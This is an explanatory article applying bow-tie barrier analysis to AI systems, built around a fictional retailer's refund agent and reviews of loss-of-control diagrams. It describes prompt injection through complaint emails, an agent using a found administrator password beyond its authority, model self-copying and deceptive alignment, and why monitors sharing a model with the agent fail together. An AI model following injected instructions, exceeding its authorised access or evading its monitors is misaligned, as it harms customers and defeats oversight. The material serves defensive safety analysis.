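# Barrier-based risk analysis of AI systems: failure pathways, safeguards and evidence that the safeguards work

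## What a barrier analysis contains

Barrier analysis is a way of assessing risk by examining what stands between a cause and the harm it could do. The analyst writes out the sequence of events that would lead from the cause to the harm (the *failure pathway*), marks every measure meant to interrupt it (the *safeguards*), and looks for evidence that each safeguard works. A safeguard is called a *barrier* when the emphasis is on its place on the pathway. Operators of chemical plants, oil platforms, nuclear stations and aircraft have used this method for decades. AI developers and safety researchers have since applied it to misuse of models by people, unauthorised actions by software agents, and the loss of human control over AI systems.

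Analysts usually draw the result as a bow-tie diagram, in which causes on the left lead to a knot in the middle and consequences fan out to the right. The process industry's guide to these diagrams is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute.

### A bow-tie for one agent

A fictional retailer uses an AI agent, meaning a language model that can operate other software, to handle complaints. The agent reads incoming email, looks up orders in the customer database and pays refunds. The company has authorised it to open only the record of the customer who is complaining, and to refund no more than £100.

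The drawing starts with the *hazard*, the source of potential harm. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) advises teams to state the hazard's scale and location, because a generic hazard leads to a generic diagram. For example, "LPG" is too generic, and a team should instead write "storing 50 tons of LPG in a bullet" (a type of pressure vessel). "An AI agent" is likewise too vague. The retailer's hazard is an agent with live access to the records of 200,000 customers and to the payment system. Nothing has gone wrong at this stage. The company wants the agent to have some access because the agent cannot pay refunds without it.

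The *top event*, at the centre, is the moment when control over the hazard is lost. Here it is "the agent acts outside its authorised scope". No customer has been harmed yet, though harm is close. Wolters Kluwer, which sells bow-tie software, says that choosing the exact moment is largely subjective and pragmatic. For the retailer, the top event occurs when an unauthorised action takes effect in a company system, so an attempt that a barrier blocks does not count.

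Manton and colleagues put the consequences next, before the threats, because a team defines the causes better once it has pictured the damage. The right side of the retailer's diagram shows two consequences: customers' personal data reaches an outsider, and company money reaches a fraudster's account.

A *threat* is a cause that can start a failure pathway, and the retailer's diagram has two on the left. In one, a fraudster sends a complaint containing hidden instructions to export records or pay a certain account, and the agent follows them. Security engineers call this prompt injection. In the other, which involves no outsider, the agent cannot resolve a complaint within its limits, comes across an administrator's password in an old email thread, and uses it.

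Manton and colleagues require a threat to be specific and able to cause the top event on its own if no barriers existed. A missing or broken barrier is therefore never a threat. In their example, a car with failed brakes does not go out of control while parked in a garage, so the threat is driving at speed rather than the brake failure.

*Preventive barriers* sit between the threats and the top event. All traffic from the retailer's agent to company systems must pass through a permission gateway. The gateway checks each request against the current complaint and the £100 limit, and blocks any request that doesn't fit both, whatever password it carries. The retailer also has an action monitor, a separate program that checks each step the agent plans and halts the session before a suspicious step runs. Both barriers are on both threat lines.

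*Mitigative barriers* stand between the top event and its consequences. A database cut-off on the line to the data leak closes the agent's connection once a session has opened more than twenty customer records, which limits the leak to about twenty of the 200,000 customers. A payment hold on the line to the stolen money delays each refund for 24 hours while a finance clerk checks the list and cancels any wrong refunds.

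Each line through the diagram, from one threat through the knot to one consequence, is a separate failure pathway, so a diagram with two threats and two consequences has four pathways. A pathway leads to the full damage only if every barrier along it fails or falls short.

A barrier analysis also includes *escalation factors*, which are conditions that weaken a barrier. Wolters Kluwer gives the example of an electric door that stops working in a power cut. In the retailer's case, engineers switch the action monitor off for a load test and forget to switch it on again. This cannot cause the top event by itself, but it leaves the pathway with one fewer working barrier than the drawing shows. A similar failure happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Manton and colleagues recount that staff took a tank's overfill shut-off switch out of service for maintenance and did not return it to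 service correctly. The depot exploded a few months later, on 11 December 2005. CCPS now prefers the term "degradation factor" and calls a measure against it a "degradation control". The retailer could add one by preventing the agent from starting while the monitor is off.

### The columns that make it an argument

So far the diagram shows which barriers should prevent harm. The analyst then adds evidence of whether each one does. For the retailer, the result might look like this.

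| Barrier | What it must do | Evidence that it does | Age of evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission gateway | Block every request outside the current complaint or above £100 | Engineers sent 500 forbidden requests; the gateway blocked them all | 3 weeks | Head of infrastructure |
| Action monitor | Halt the session before an unauthorised step runs | A red team staged 50 attacks; the monitor halted them all | 11 months, on the agent's previous model | Head of security |
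| Database cut-off | Close the connection within one second of the twenty-first record | The supplier's product description | 2 years | |
| Payment hold | Keep each refund for 24 hours, and have a clerk cancel every wrong one | | | Finance manager |

The second column holds the *performance standard*, a written, testable statement of what the barrier must achieve. "Detects misuse" does not qualify because no test could show that a barrier had failed to meet it. CCPS expects a standard to cover what the barrier does, how reliably it does it, whether it is available when needed and whether it survives the event it is meant to control.

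The evidence has to cover the whole barrier. In the conference paper *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), Johnson, Manton and colleagues point out that teams often list one piece of equipment, such as an emergency shutdown valve, when the barrier also includes the sensor that detects the pressure and the controller that decides to close the valve. Teams could easily make the same mistake with the payment hold. A log showing that refunds wait 24 hours is evidence about the software, but not about whether the clerk would still catch an improper refund at the end of a long list.

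The test evidence in the monitor's row is out of date. A *red team*, people or systems engaged to try to defeat the safeguards, failed in all fifty of its attempts, but the company has since replaced the model behind the agent. The new model may phrase its plans in ways the monitor has never processed. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar problem in industrial dashboards, where a barrier shown as healthy "right now" may have that status because of data that someone entered months or years before.

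The last column lists the *barrier owner*, the person or organisation accountable for keeping the barrier working. Manton and colleagues say the owner should be a single role on each site. The database cut-off has no owner, which may be why nobody has tested it in two years. The supplier's description in its evidence cell supports the claim that the company bought a cut-off, but is little evidence that it works in this database.

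The evidence cell for the payment hold is empty, which is itself a finding. Manton and colleagues describe a colour code for the condition of barriers: green for one that works as designed, amber for one that works below its intended level, and red for one that is unavailable or badly degraded. Some companies add white for a barrier that nobody has assessed or for which no operating data exist. The payment hold is white and should not be treated as green or red. The clerk may be very good at catching false refunds, but nobody has checked. Because the hold is the only barrier between the top event and the stolen money, the retailer is relying on an assumption on that side of the diagram. The retailer can test the hold by slipping some false refunds into the list and counting how many the clerk cancels. Until someone does that, the company has no grounds for citing the hold in an argument that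 the agent is acceptably safe.

Johnson and colleagues report that some companies tried scoring barriers numerically but moved away from it because the weightings grew complicated and people could game them. Simple colours were enough, and they left more of the meeting for deciding what to repair.

### Where the method comes from

The thinking behind barriers began with physical energy. William Haddon, an American injury researcher, saw that hurricanes, car crashes and gunshot wounds all do damage because too much energy reaches a person or structure, or reaches it too fast. He set out ways of interrupting this process in *On the escape of tigers* (1970) and *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies* (1973). Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon’s Matrix, and Road Safety* gives the first three in order: preventing the build-up of energy, failing that reducing the amount,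 and failing that preventing its release.

The same order applies to the retailer, even though no energy is involved. Before adding a fifth barrier, the company could ask whether the agent needs access to the payment system at all, or whether it could draft refunds for a person to pay. Removing that access would reduce the hazard and therefore the need for barriers.

In 1990 the psychologist James Reason published the accident model that became known as the Swiss cheese model. Each barrier is a slice, and its weaknesses are the holes. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on the metaphor's use in patient safety, the holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they all happen to line up. CCPS presents the bow-tie as a related but more structured model, with a separate row of slices for each threat and each consequence. It also warns that underfunding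 or late maintenance can affect many barriers at the same time. When a single cause disables several barriers at once, the holes don't line up by chance, and engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

Random chance is a poor model of a fraudster who can send the agent a thousand differently worded complaints to search for holes in the safeguards.

A bow-tie diagram combines two older diagrams, the fault tree and the event tree. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, linking them with AND and OR gates. An event tree starts from an event and works forward, splitting at each barrier into a branch where the barrier succeeds and a branch where it fails. CCPS describes the bow-tie as a fault tree turned on its side and connected to an event tree at the top event, though it stresses the differences. A bow-tie is usually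 qualitative, and it leaves out the branches that end because a barrier succeeds. It also hides the gates, but their logic still applies. In a fault tree, a barrier appears as "demand on barrier AND barrier fails", where a *demand* is an occasion when the barrier has to act. Each forbidden request that reaches the retailer's gateway is one demand.

CCPS traces the earliest known mention of the bow-tie to Imperial Chemical Industries course notes for a lecture at the University of Queensland, which historians of the method usually date to 1979. Manton and colleagues place the method's beginnings in the 1980s. They say its use spread after Lord Cullen, in his inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, criticised the industry's understanding of its hazards, and Shell responded by building bow-ties into its safety management. In the 1990s the chemical industry also developed layers of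 protection analysis, which takes one cause and one consequence at a time and quantifies the barriers between them.

### What counts as a barrier

Teams starting with a blank diagram tend to list everything they do for safety. Johnson and colleagues show a drilling contractor's bow-tie with 20 preventive and 32 mitigative barriers, and warn that such numbers give managers a false sense of security. They report that once a team applies rules for what counts as a barrier, one to five typically remain on each threat line.

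The rule in the CCPS guide is that a barrier must be "effective, independent, and auditable".

- *Effective* means that a preventive barrier can, on its own, completely stop a threat from reaching the top event. A mitigative barrier may merely reduce the harm. A barrier that has to respond to something needs all of three functions: it must detect the problem, decide what to do and act. A wall around a fuel tank needs none of them, because it works by standing there.
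- *Independent* means that the barrier does not depend on the threat or on the other barriers on its line, so that no single significant cause would degrade two of them together.
- *Auditable* means that someone can check, by inspection or test, whether the barrier meets its performance standard.

Manton and colleagues conclude that training, procedures and competence are not barriers, since none of them can stop a sequence of events already under way. They matter because they keep the barriers working, and they belong on the diagram, if anywhere, as controls on escalation factors.

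The requirement that a barrier be "effective" applies to its design, and an effective barrier can still fail. Johnson and colleagues separate a barrier's inherent strength, which is how well it works as designed, from its condition on a given day. Manton and colleagues also allow for some partial barriers, particularly on the right of the diagram. Their example is a water curtain against ammonia that might cover half of the possible wind directions and cut the impact by 70 per cent. Allowing partial barriers is useful for AI, where safeguards are seldom guaranteed to stop every case they were built for.

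A written usage policy that forbids customers to use a company's model for fraud or malware fails the requirement of effectiveness, because the text itself cannot detect or stop misuse. An auditor can confirm that the policy exists and that users ticked a box, but this is not evidence of what they did next. If a team of reviewers searches usage logs for violations and suspends the accounts responsible, the team detects, decides and acts. This enforcement is a barrier if the team acts before the harm is complete, and the policy is the rule the reviewers use to decide.

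A **refusal-trained model**, one whose developer has trained it to decline harmful requests, is a harder case. When a user asks for malware and the model declines, the model has performed all three functions and stopped the sequence. It can qualify as a barrier on that pathway, with a test record as the audit. It cannot qualify on the pathway where the retailer's agent picks up the administrator's password, because the threat there is the model's own behaviour, and a barrier inside the model is not independent of it. Prompt injection is an intermediate case, because the hidden text works on the same model that is supposed to reject it. The same measure may therefore count as a barrier on one line of a diagram and not on the next. Any test record also goes out of date, at least in part, when the developer releases a new version.

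An **output filter** comes closest to the industrial idea of a barrier. It is a separate program that scans the model's output and blocks forbidden material before it reaches the user. Auditors can test it by feeding it known samples and counting how many get through. A filter that only flags material for later review lacks the "act" function and is just one component of a barrier. The filter's independence also needs checking. If the developer built it from the same model or trained it on the same examples, a request in an unusual language or a simple code could get past both the model's refusal and the filter.

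A barrier's position matters as much as its quality. A filter on the retailer's outgoing email could stop customer records from reaching the fraudster, which would make it a mitigative barrier on the line to the data leak. It would not stop the fraudulent refund, which goes through the payment system.

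## How safeguard failures combine

A diagram of barriers does not show how often harm gets past all of them. To estimate that, an analyst needs the frequency of the threat and, for each barrier, the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), which is the share of demands on which the barrier does not do its job. In layers of protection analysis, the analyst multiplies these numbers:

frequency of harm = frequency of threat × PFD of barrier 1 × PFD of barrier 2 × PFD of barrier 3

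The retailer's pathway from prompt injection to stolen money has three barriers: the action monitor, the permission gateway and the payment hold. Suppose fraudsters send 2,000 malicious complaints a year and each barrier fails on 1 demand in 10. The monitor misses 200, the gateway misses 20 of those, and the finance clerk misses 2 of those 20 at the payment hold. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so the retailer loses money twice a year. Its managers can compare that figure with the losses they have decided to tolerate, and add or improve a barrier if it is too high.

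The failure rate of 1 in 10 is a round number for the example. The gateway failed less often than that in its 500 tests. The monitor's fifty tests without a failure could not, on their own, rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

Multiplying is valid only if the gateway's 1 in 10 is its failure rate on the 200 complaints the monitor missed. Engineers usually test a barrier by itself, on demands of every kind. The rate they measure equals the rate on those 200 complaints only if the barriers fail independently, so that a miss by the monitor makes a miss by the gateway neither more nor less likely. If the gateway tends to miss the same complaints as the monitor, more get through than multiplication would give. Rausand and Lundteigen call this tendency positive dependence in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering.

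This is why layers of protection analysis includes only independent, auditable barriers. Including a dependent layer would count the same protection twice, and an untested layer has no measured failure rate to use in the calculation. The payment hold is untested, so a careful analyst would set its probability of failure on demand to 1 and estimate losses at 20 a year instead of 2.

### Failures with a shared cause

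Real barriers are seldom fully independent, so engineers need a way to account for dependence in their calculations. The most widely used method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The analyst divides each barrier's failures into those whose cause affects only that barrier and those whose cause disables the other barriers too. β is the fraction of failures in the second group.

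Suppose all three of the retailer's barriers rely on the same order database, and the company's rule for each is to let refunds pass when the database doesn't respond, so that honest customers do not have to wait. If database outages account for a tenth of each barrier's failures, β is 0.1. Each PFD of 0.1 then consists of 0.01 from outages and 0.09 from everything else. A fraudulent refund gets through if there is an outage, or if all three barriers happen to fail separately:

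0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.01 + 0.000729 ≈ 0.0107

That gives about 21 losses a year, more than ten times the figure for independent barriers. Each barrier still stops nine complaints in ten when engineers test it alone, so separate tests would not reveal how much weaker the later barriers are against the complaints that reach them. The second misses 18 per cent of the complaints that get past the first, and the third misses 59 per cent of those that get past both, because most of them arrive during an outage that has disabled the third barrier.

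| Number of barriers, each with a PFD of 0.1 | Successes per 1,000 attempts if independent | If a tenth of failures are shared | If all failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 18.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 10.7 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 100 |

Adding barriers reduces only the separate failures. The shared ones stay at 10 in 1,000, so a fourth barrier hardly changes the total. If the retailer instead cut the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth, its three existing barriers would let through about 2 in 1,000.

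Engineers choose β from failure data, expert judgement or a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions about topics such as physical separation, staff training and environment. It gives values of 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older checklist by Humphreys goes up to 30 per cent, for equipment rated worst on every factor. At that level, three barriers would let through 30 attempts in 1,000. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the IEC checklist's scores seem arbitrary and that many of its questions are ambiguous.

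The model is also crude. It assumes that a shared cause always disables every barrier, whereas a real one might disable two out of three. Fleming defined it for identical components, and a monitor, a gateway and a clerk are far from identical. The figure of 10.7 therefore illustrates how much a small shared fraction matters, but it is not a usable failure rate for AI safeguards. The nuclear industry has well-established evidence that shared causes matter in practice. The American regulator, the NRC, says that the increased potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of a power station fault's significance.

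### What AI safeguards share

An outage is at least visible. A type of demand that is hard for every barrier does similar damage and is much easier to miss. Suppose nine in ten of the malicious complaints are crude, and each barrier misses 5 per cent of them. The remaining tenth present the fraudster's account as the customer's new bank details. All three barriers compare the refund with the complaint, but here the complaint itself is false, and each barrier misses 55 per cent. On average each barrier still fails 1 time in 10, and on any particular complaint the three fail independently. Even so, nearly 17 attempts in 1,000 succeed:

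0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.0168

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. The chance that a flaw escapes both is the product of their average failure rates, plus the covariance of those rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together from case to case. For any two of the retailer's barriers, the product is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.0225, so the pair lets through 32.5 attempts in 1,000, compared with 10 if the covariance were zero.

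Using one base model for both the agent and its monitor is likely to increase the covariance. Ghanem argues that a model prone to a certain kind of flaw also tends to rate that flaw as unlikely to be wrong, so it doesn't flag it. If the retailer's agent mistakes an email for a legitimate instruction, a monitor built on the same model could make the same mistake.

Buying the monitor from another company may help less than the retailer expects, because developers train their models on overlapping public data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions agreed more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend after correcting for the agreement that accuracy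 alone would produce. If the trend continues, a better replacement monitor could be more reliable than the old one but less independent of the agent.

AI coding agents from different suppliers can make the same mistake. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated this experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. They ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed an entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs, across different agent systems and languages, made the same geometrical error. They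 drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covered twelve models and five languages. According to Ghanem, it found that combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Both studies are preprints. They concern programming, so their ratios don't transfer to monitors and filters, but they do give a safety team good reason not to assume that two safeguards fail independently merely because they use different models.

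When safeguards share infrastructure, one fault can disable both a barrier and the means of repairing it. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (Arnaboldi and Aspinall, 2022) analyses the outage that took Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram offline for about six hours in October 2021. A faulty update to the company's network got past an automatic check. The servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook then withdrew from the internet, as a safety procedure required. Each measure had a sensible purpose, but a security response also blocked remote access, the quickest way to make the repair, so engineers had to go to the machines in person. An AI developer could create a similar problem by running an agent, its monitor and the emergency stop through the same login system.

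A single switch can have the same effect. If the retailer has one "test mode" setting that turns off both the action monitor and the database cut-off, an engineer who forgets to reset it removes a barrier from each side of the diagram. How long the mistake lasts depends on how often someone checks. For two identical components that fail silently, Rausand and Lundteigen give this approximation for the average PFD of the pair:

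[(1 − β) × λ × τ]² / 3 + (β × λ × τ) / 2

Here λ is the rate of silent failures and τ is the time between tests, assuming each test finds every fault. If each component fails silently once in five years, β is 0.1 and engineers test once a year, the pair is out of action about 2.1 per cent of the time. Testing every three months reduces this to 0.3 per cent. The shared cause accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining downtime, because frequent testing reduces coincidental failures faster than shared ones.

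### Attackers choose their demands

In the examples so far, malicious complaints have arrived in a fixed mixture. A fixed mixture is a reasonable assumption for pressure surges in a pipe, but fraudsters can change what they send.

A fraudster who finds that the story about new bank details works will stop sending crude complaints, and may tell others. If all 2,000 attempts take that form, each barrier fails 55 per cent of the time, and about 166 in 1,000 attempts succeed (0.55³). The retailer then has about 333 losses a year instead of the original 2. This is worse than the table's last column, where the barriers always fail together, because the attackers have raised each barrier's own failure rate above the PFD of 1 in 10, which was an average over the earlier mix of complaints.

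Attackers who learn nothing from a failed attempt can still try again. If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a fraudster has an even chance of at least one success after 693 attempts. At the beta-factor figure of 10.7 in 1,000, the same chance takes 65 attempts. A fraudster using a program to write the emails could send either number in a day.

Fraudsters can also look for a pathway with fewer barriers. Suppose the retailer pays some refunds in gift cards, which skip the 24-hour payment hold. Only two barriers block this pathway, and even if they are independent, 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. If the fraudsters notice, they can send all 2,000 attempts a year that way and succeed 20 times. The improvement from adding the payment hold to bank refunds then disappears. The analyst entered the frequency of each threat as a fixed number, but it depends partly on where the barriers are.

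Ghanem adds that attacks on one AI model often work on others with a similar structure, so the effort of finding one weakness can serve for attacks on many targets. Demands on safeguards can also be non-random without a human attacker. If an agent responds to a blocked request by trying another route, its next demand depends on the last failed attempt.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment of AI risks and ways to manage them, recommended layered protection but warned that the approach was unlikely to be enough by itself because it focuses on preventing accidents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have made their systems harder to attack, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

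### How much credit to give to layers

Engineers call the use of several layers of protection *defence in depth*. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds versions of it in nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and cybersecurity, all fields where failure has serious consequences, systems are complex and threats are hard to predict. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls it a core principle of risk management and says developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input and output filters and other monitors.

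It is doubtful that the safeguard layers inside an AI model are really separate. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven techniques for making models behave as their developers intend. They listed seven conditions that could defeat such a technique and judged which techniques each condition would affect. The conditions include a sudden jump in a model's abilities and judging an answer being about as hard as producing it. Another is deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues others later.

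Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies train models today: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai found that the same five conditions could defeat all three. Other combinations, such as debate and representation engineering, have fewer failure conditions in common. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly affects both is that the model generalises dangerously from its training.

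If ten techniques each fail 1 time in 10 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 1 time in 10, so using ten techniques gives no more protection than using one.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and give no value for β. They reasoned about each technique instead of measuring failures, and their table and text sometimes disagree. In the text, iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker models, is described as possibly vulnerable to deception and collusion, but it is marked in the table as vulnerable to neither. Two techniques could also share a weakness without failing at the same moment. The paper doesn't cover monitoring and other controls applied after training, which should be easier to make independent. Its result still gives analysts a good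 reason to draw several rounds of similar training as one barrier until someone shows that they fail separately.

Dung and Mai still think layering is better than looking for one perfect technique. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long experience of assessing safety-critical systems, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that they have little doubt diverse components make a system more reliable, but that it is very difficult to work out by how much. A developer may therefore have good reason to add a layer without being justified in multiplying the estimated risk by that layer's failure rate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. This gap matters for any loss-of-control estimate that treats safeguards as independent.

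Imperfect layers can still be worth having. In the retailer's case, with a tenth of failures shared (β = 0.1), three barriers reduce successful attempts from 100 in 1,000 to fewer than 11. With a β of 0.3, they reduce them to 30. When Ron and colleagues combined programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Voting corrected many individual mistakes, but could not correct one that two members of a trio shared.

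Additional layers also make attacks take more effort and give defenders more time to notice them. The fraudster has an even chance of succeeding within 7 attempts against one barrier, and within 65 against three barriers with a β of 0.1. If the security team suspends the fraudster's account after 1 in every 20 blocked attempts, on average, the chance of stealing money before suspension is 69 per cent with one barrier and 18 per cent with three. It would be 2 per cent if the three barriers failed independently.

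Layering gives considerable protection against attackers who have to search for a method that works, but much less against those who already have one. A fraudster who starts with the story about new bank details has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding before being suspended, despite all three barriers. The calculation also ends with the first suspension, whereas a real fraudster may open another account.

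To stop that method, the retailer needs a barrier that uses different evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI safety methods, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted source cannot defeat them all. The clerk could compare the refund account with the bank details the customer gave when buying the goods, which the fraudster's email cannot change. Suppose this new check also fails 1 time in 10, but equally often on crude and clever complaints. The clerk is then no more accurate on average than before, but losses from 2,000 attempts with the bank-details story fall from 333 to about 60.

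The clerk should also reach a decision before seeing the monitor's decision. Ghanem warns that reviewers lose their independence when they read a machine's verdict first. He also recommends fixed-rule tools, such as the retailer's gateway, wherever a rule can express what the company wants to prevent. These tools don't share a language model's blind spots, though they miss anything their rules don't cover.

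Ghanem's proposal for measuring dependence would suit the retailer's agent and monitor. Testers give the monitor one set of mistakes that the agent made and another set from an unrelated source, then divide its miss rate on the first set by its miss rate on the second. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates that the agent and monitor tend to fail on the same cases. If the monitor misses 10 per cent of the unrelated mistakes but 30 per cent of the agent's, the ratio is 3, and the retailer should use 30 per cent to calculate how many of the agent's mistakes the monitor will miss. The retailer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either model.

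## Diagrams of AI failure pathways and the systems-theory objection

Any calculation of how barriers combine starts from a diagram of the failure pathways, and it omits the risk from any pathway missing from the diagram. Most published diagrams for advanced AI come from desk analysis, in which analysts drew on other industries' methods, developers' safety policies and earlier scenarios without running experiments. This kind of evidence about safeguards is the easiest to produce, and it influences which safeguards people later test.

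### Early sketches

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries, including finance, aviation and nuclear power. They wrote for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as people on a wide variety of mental tasks. Their examples included two bow-ties, which they described in words.

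In one diagram, the top event is that a model copies itself during or just after training. This could happen if the model has access to the training software or to extra hardware, or persuades a person to give it access. The preventive barriers include air gapping (keeping the machines off any outside network) and a rule that several people must approve access. If the model copies itself, the copies may evade the off switch or go unnoticed, or staff may not know whether they have found them all. The mitigative barriers are physical access controls, automatic detection of copies and incident response plans.

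In the other, users get round the limits on how often they may query a model by opening several accounts, stealing other people's access keys or using one key on many devices. Authentication, limits per internet address and a cap on devices per key are meant to prevent this. Users who succeed could train a rival model on the outputs, unless automatic alerts, human review or account suspension stop them.

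A company could build and test most of the second diagram with ordinary software. The first diagram needs more work because access controls appear on both sides of it. A model that had already used persuasion to get past these controls would face them again, and an analyst who multiplied failure rates would count them twice. Neither diagram includes performance standards or barrier owners, though Koessler and Schuett offered them only to show how the method works.

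They considered bow-tie diagrams unsuitable for risks such as competition between AI companies, because a bow-tie assumes a linear chain of causes and leaves out interactions between them. They also noted that drawing one often records what people already know without producing new knowledge, and that a finished diagram can help an attacker, so some need strong protection.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for general-purpose AI that standards writers can copy from freely. Each entry describes a source of risk or a measure against one, but does not specify when to use the measure. An analyst can search the catalogue for threats and barriers missing from a diagram. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that it is not exhaustive, and they label some measures experimental because researchers know little about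 their drawbacks. They also note that a measure can itself create risk. For example, the retailer's action monitor reads customers' records, which gives an intruder another place to steal them from.

### A bow-tie for loss of control

Touzet and colleagues' 2025 review of risk modelling includes a bow-tie diagram for loss of control in a table of techniques. The top event is that humans lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. The left side lists three threats: the AI develops emergent capabilities (abilities its developers did not plan), improves itself rapidly and repeatedly, or is deceptively aligned.

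A threat must be specific and able to cause the top event by itself. Emergent capabilities do not meet this rule, because a model could turn out to be unexpectedly good at chemistry and still stay within its limits. The new ability increases the hazard but is not a threat in this sense. Deceptive alignment comes closer to meeting the rule, but the diagram needs an action that a barrier could stop, such as a model with concealed goals copying itself to an outside server.

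The diagram shows three consequences on the right: the AI pursues its own goals, it acquires new resources, and there is a global catastrophic impact. The first nearly restates the top event, and the second is a step towards harm. Only the third is a harm, and the diagram doesn't explain how it would happen. Touzet and colleagues say that a well-formed scenario should list its preconditions, intermediate events and final harm, and show where barriers may fail. Their example has only a phrase for each node, which is too little to do this.

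The diagram has six barriers, none of which has an owner. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) helps identify which ones exist, because it reconstructs a typical developer's safeguards from public documents and some assumptions of its own. The tests and owners suggested here are illustrations.

| Barrier | In use today? | Possible test | Who would have to run it |
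|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming to detect anomalous behaviour | Yes, at large developers | Plant a known fault and see whether the team finds it | The developer's testers or outside ones |
| Constrained computing resources | In part, as checks on what agents use | Have an agent request more than its quota | The data centre's operator |
| Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings | Mainly in research | Train a model with a known hidden goal and see whether analysts find it | Researchers, with a manager who can stop a release |
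| Coordinated international shutdown | No publicly known protocol | A joint exercise | Governments and data-centre operators |
| Human-in-the-loop oversight | Yes, for some actions, such as adding code | Slip known bad actions into the reviewer's queue | The reviewer's manager |
| Pre-planned incident response | Yes, though quality is hard to judge from outside | A timed drill | The developer's incident lead |

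The diagram should list red teaming as evidence about other barriers, rather than where it is now, because red teaming can reveal that a model behaves badly but does not stop the behaviour. The same applies to interpretability tools unless someone acts on their results. Touzet and colleagues describe the results of interpretability research so far as limited.

The diagram puts human oversight on the mitigative side, after humans have lost effective control. But if the person approving the agent's actions can still stop it, the top event has not happened. Human oversight makes sense as a barrier there only if the overseer is outside the agent's own approval process, such as a bank employee who can refuse its transfers.

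A computing quota is the best candidate of the six. It works even if nobody notices a problem, and engineers can test it. It would slow self-improvement but would do little to stop a deceptive model from causing harm within its quota.

### Six pathways to catastrophe

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) models each of six risks as a hazard, an event and a consequence, and indicates where measures could go. "Upstream" measures act on the hazard or its development, and "downstream" measures act later.

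The biological pathway resembles an industrial bow-tie. A developer releases a biological design tool, and a malicious person uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen. The developer can limit the tool's capabilities upstream, and other measures downstream can make a pandemic less likely or less severe. The cyber pathway is similar, with better defences downstream of the model and damage limitation after an attack. Upstream and downstream measures both exist, and someone could test a tool's abilities before and after a restriction. But Chin describes types of measure, without naming a particular filter to test or an agency to hold responsible.

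For sudden loss of control, Chin uses a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons, builds drones and causes human extinction. The main measure is to halt development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research, which leaves almost no safeguards between loss of control and extinction. Someone must have the authority to order the halt. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents mention a power to pause or restrict models but don't say who holds it, though a company may have assigned it internally.

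Gradual loss of control starts with AI systems that people want for their general capabilities. The systems displace human workers, and people lose their autonomy. Chin sees little scope for upstream measures here and looks instead to how societies integrate AI and meet people's needs. There is no single occasion on which these policies must work, so they never face a demand in the engineering sense. An analyst could track employment or incomes, but could not calculate the policies' probability of failure on demand.

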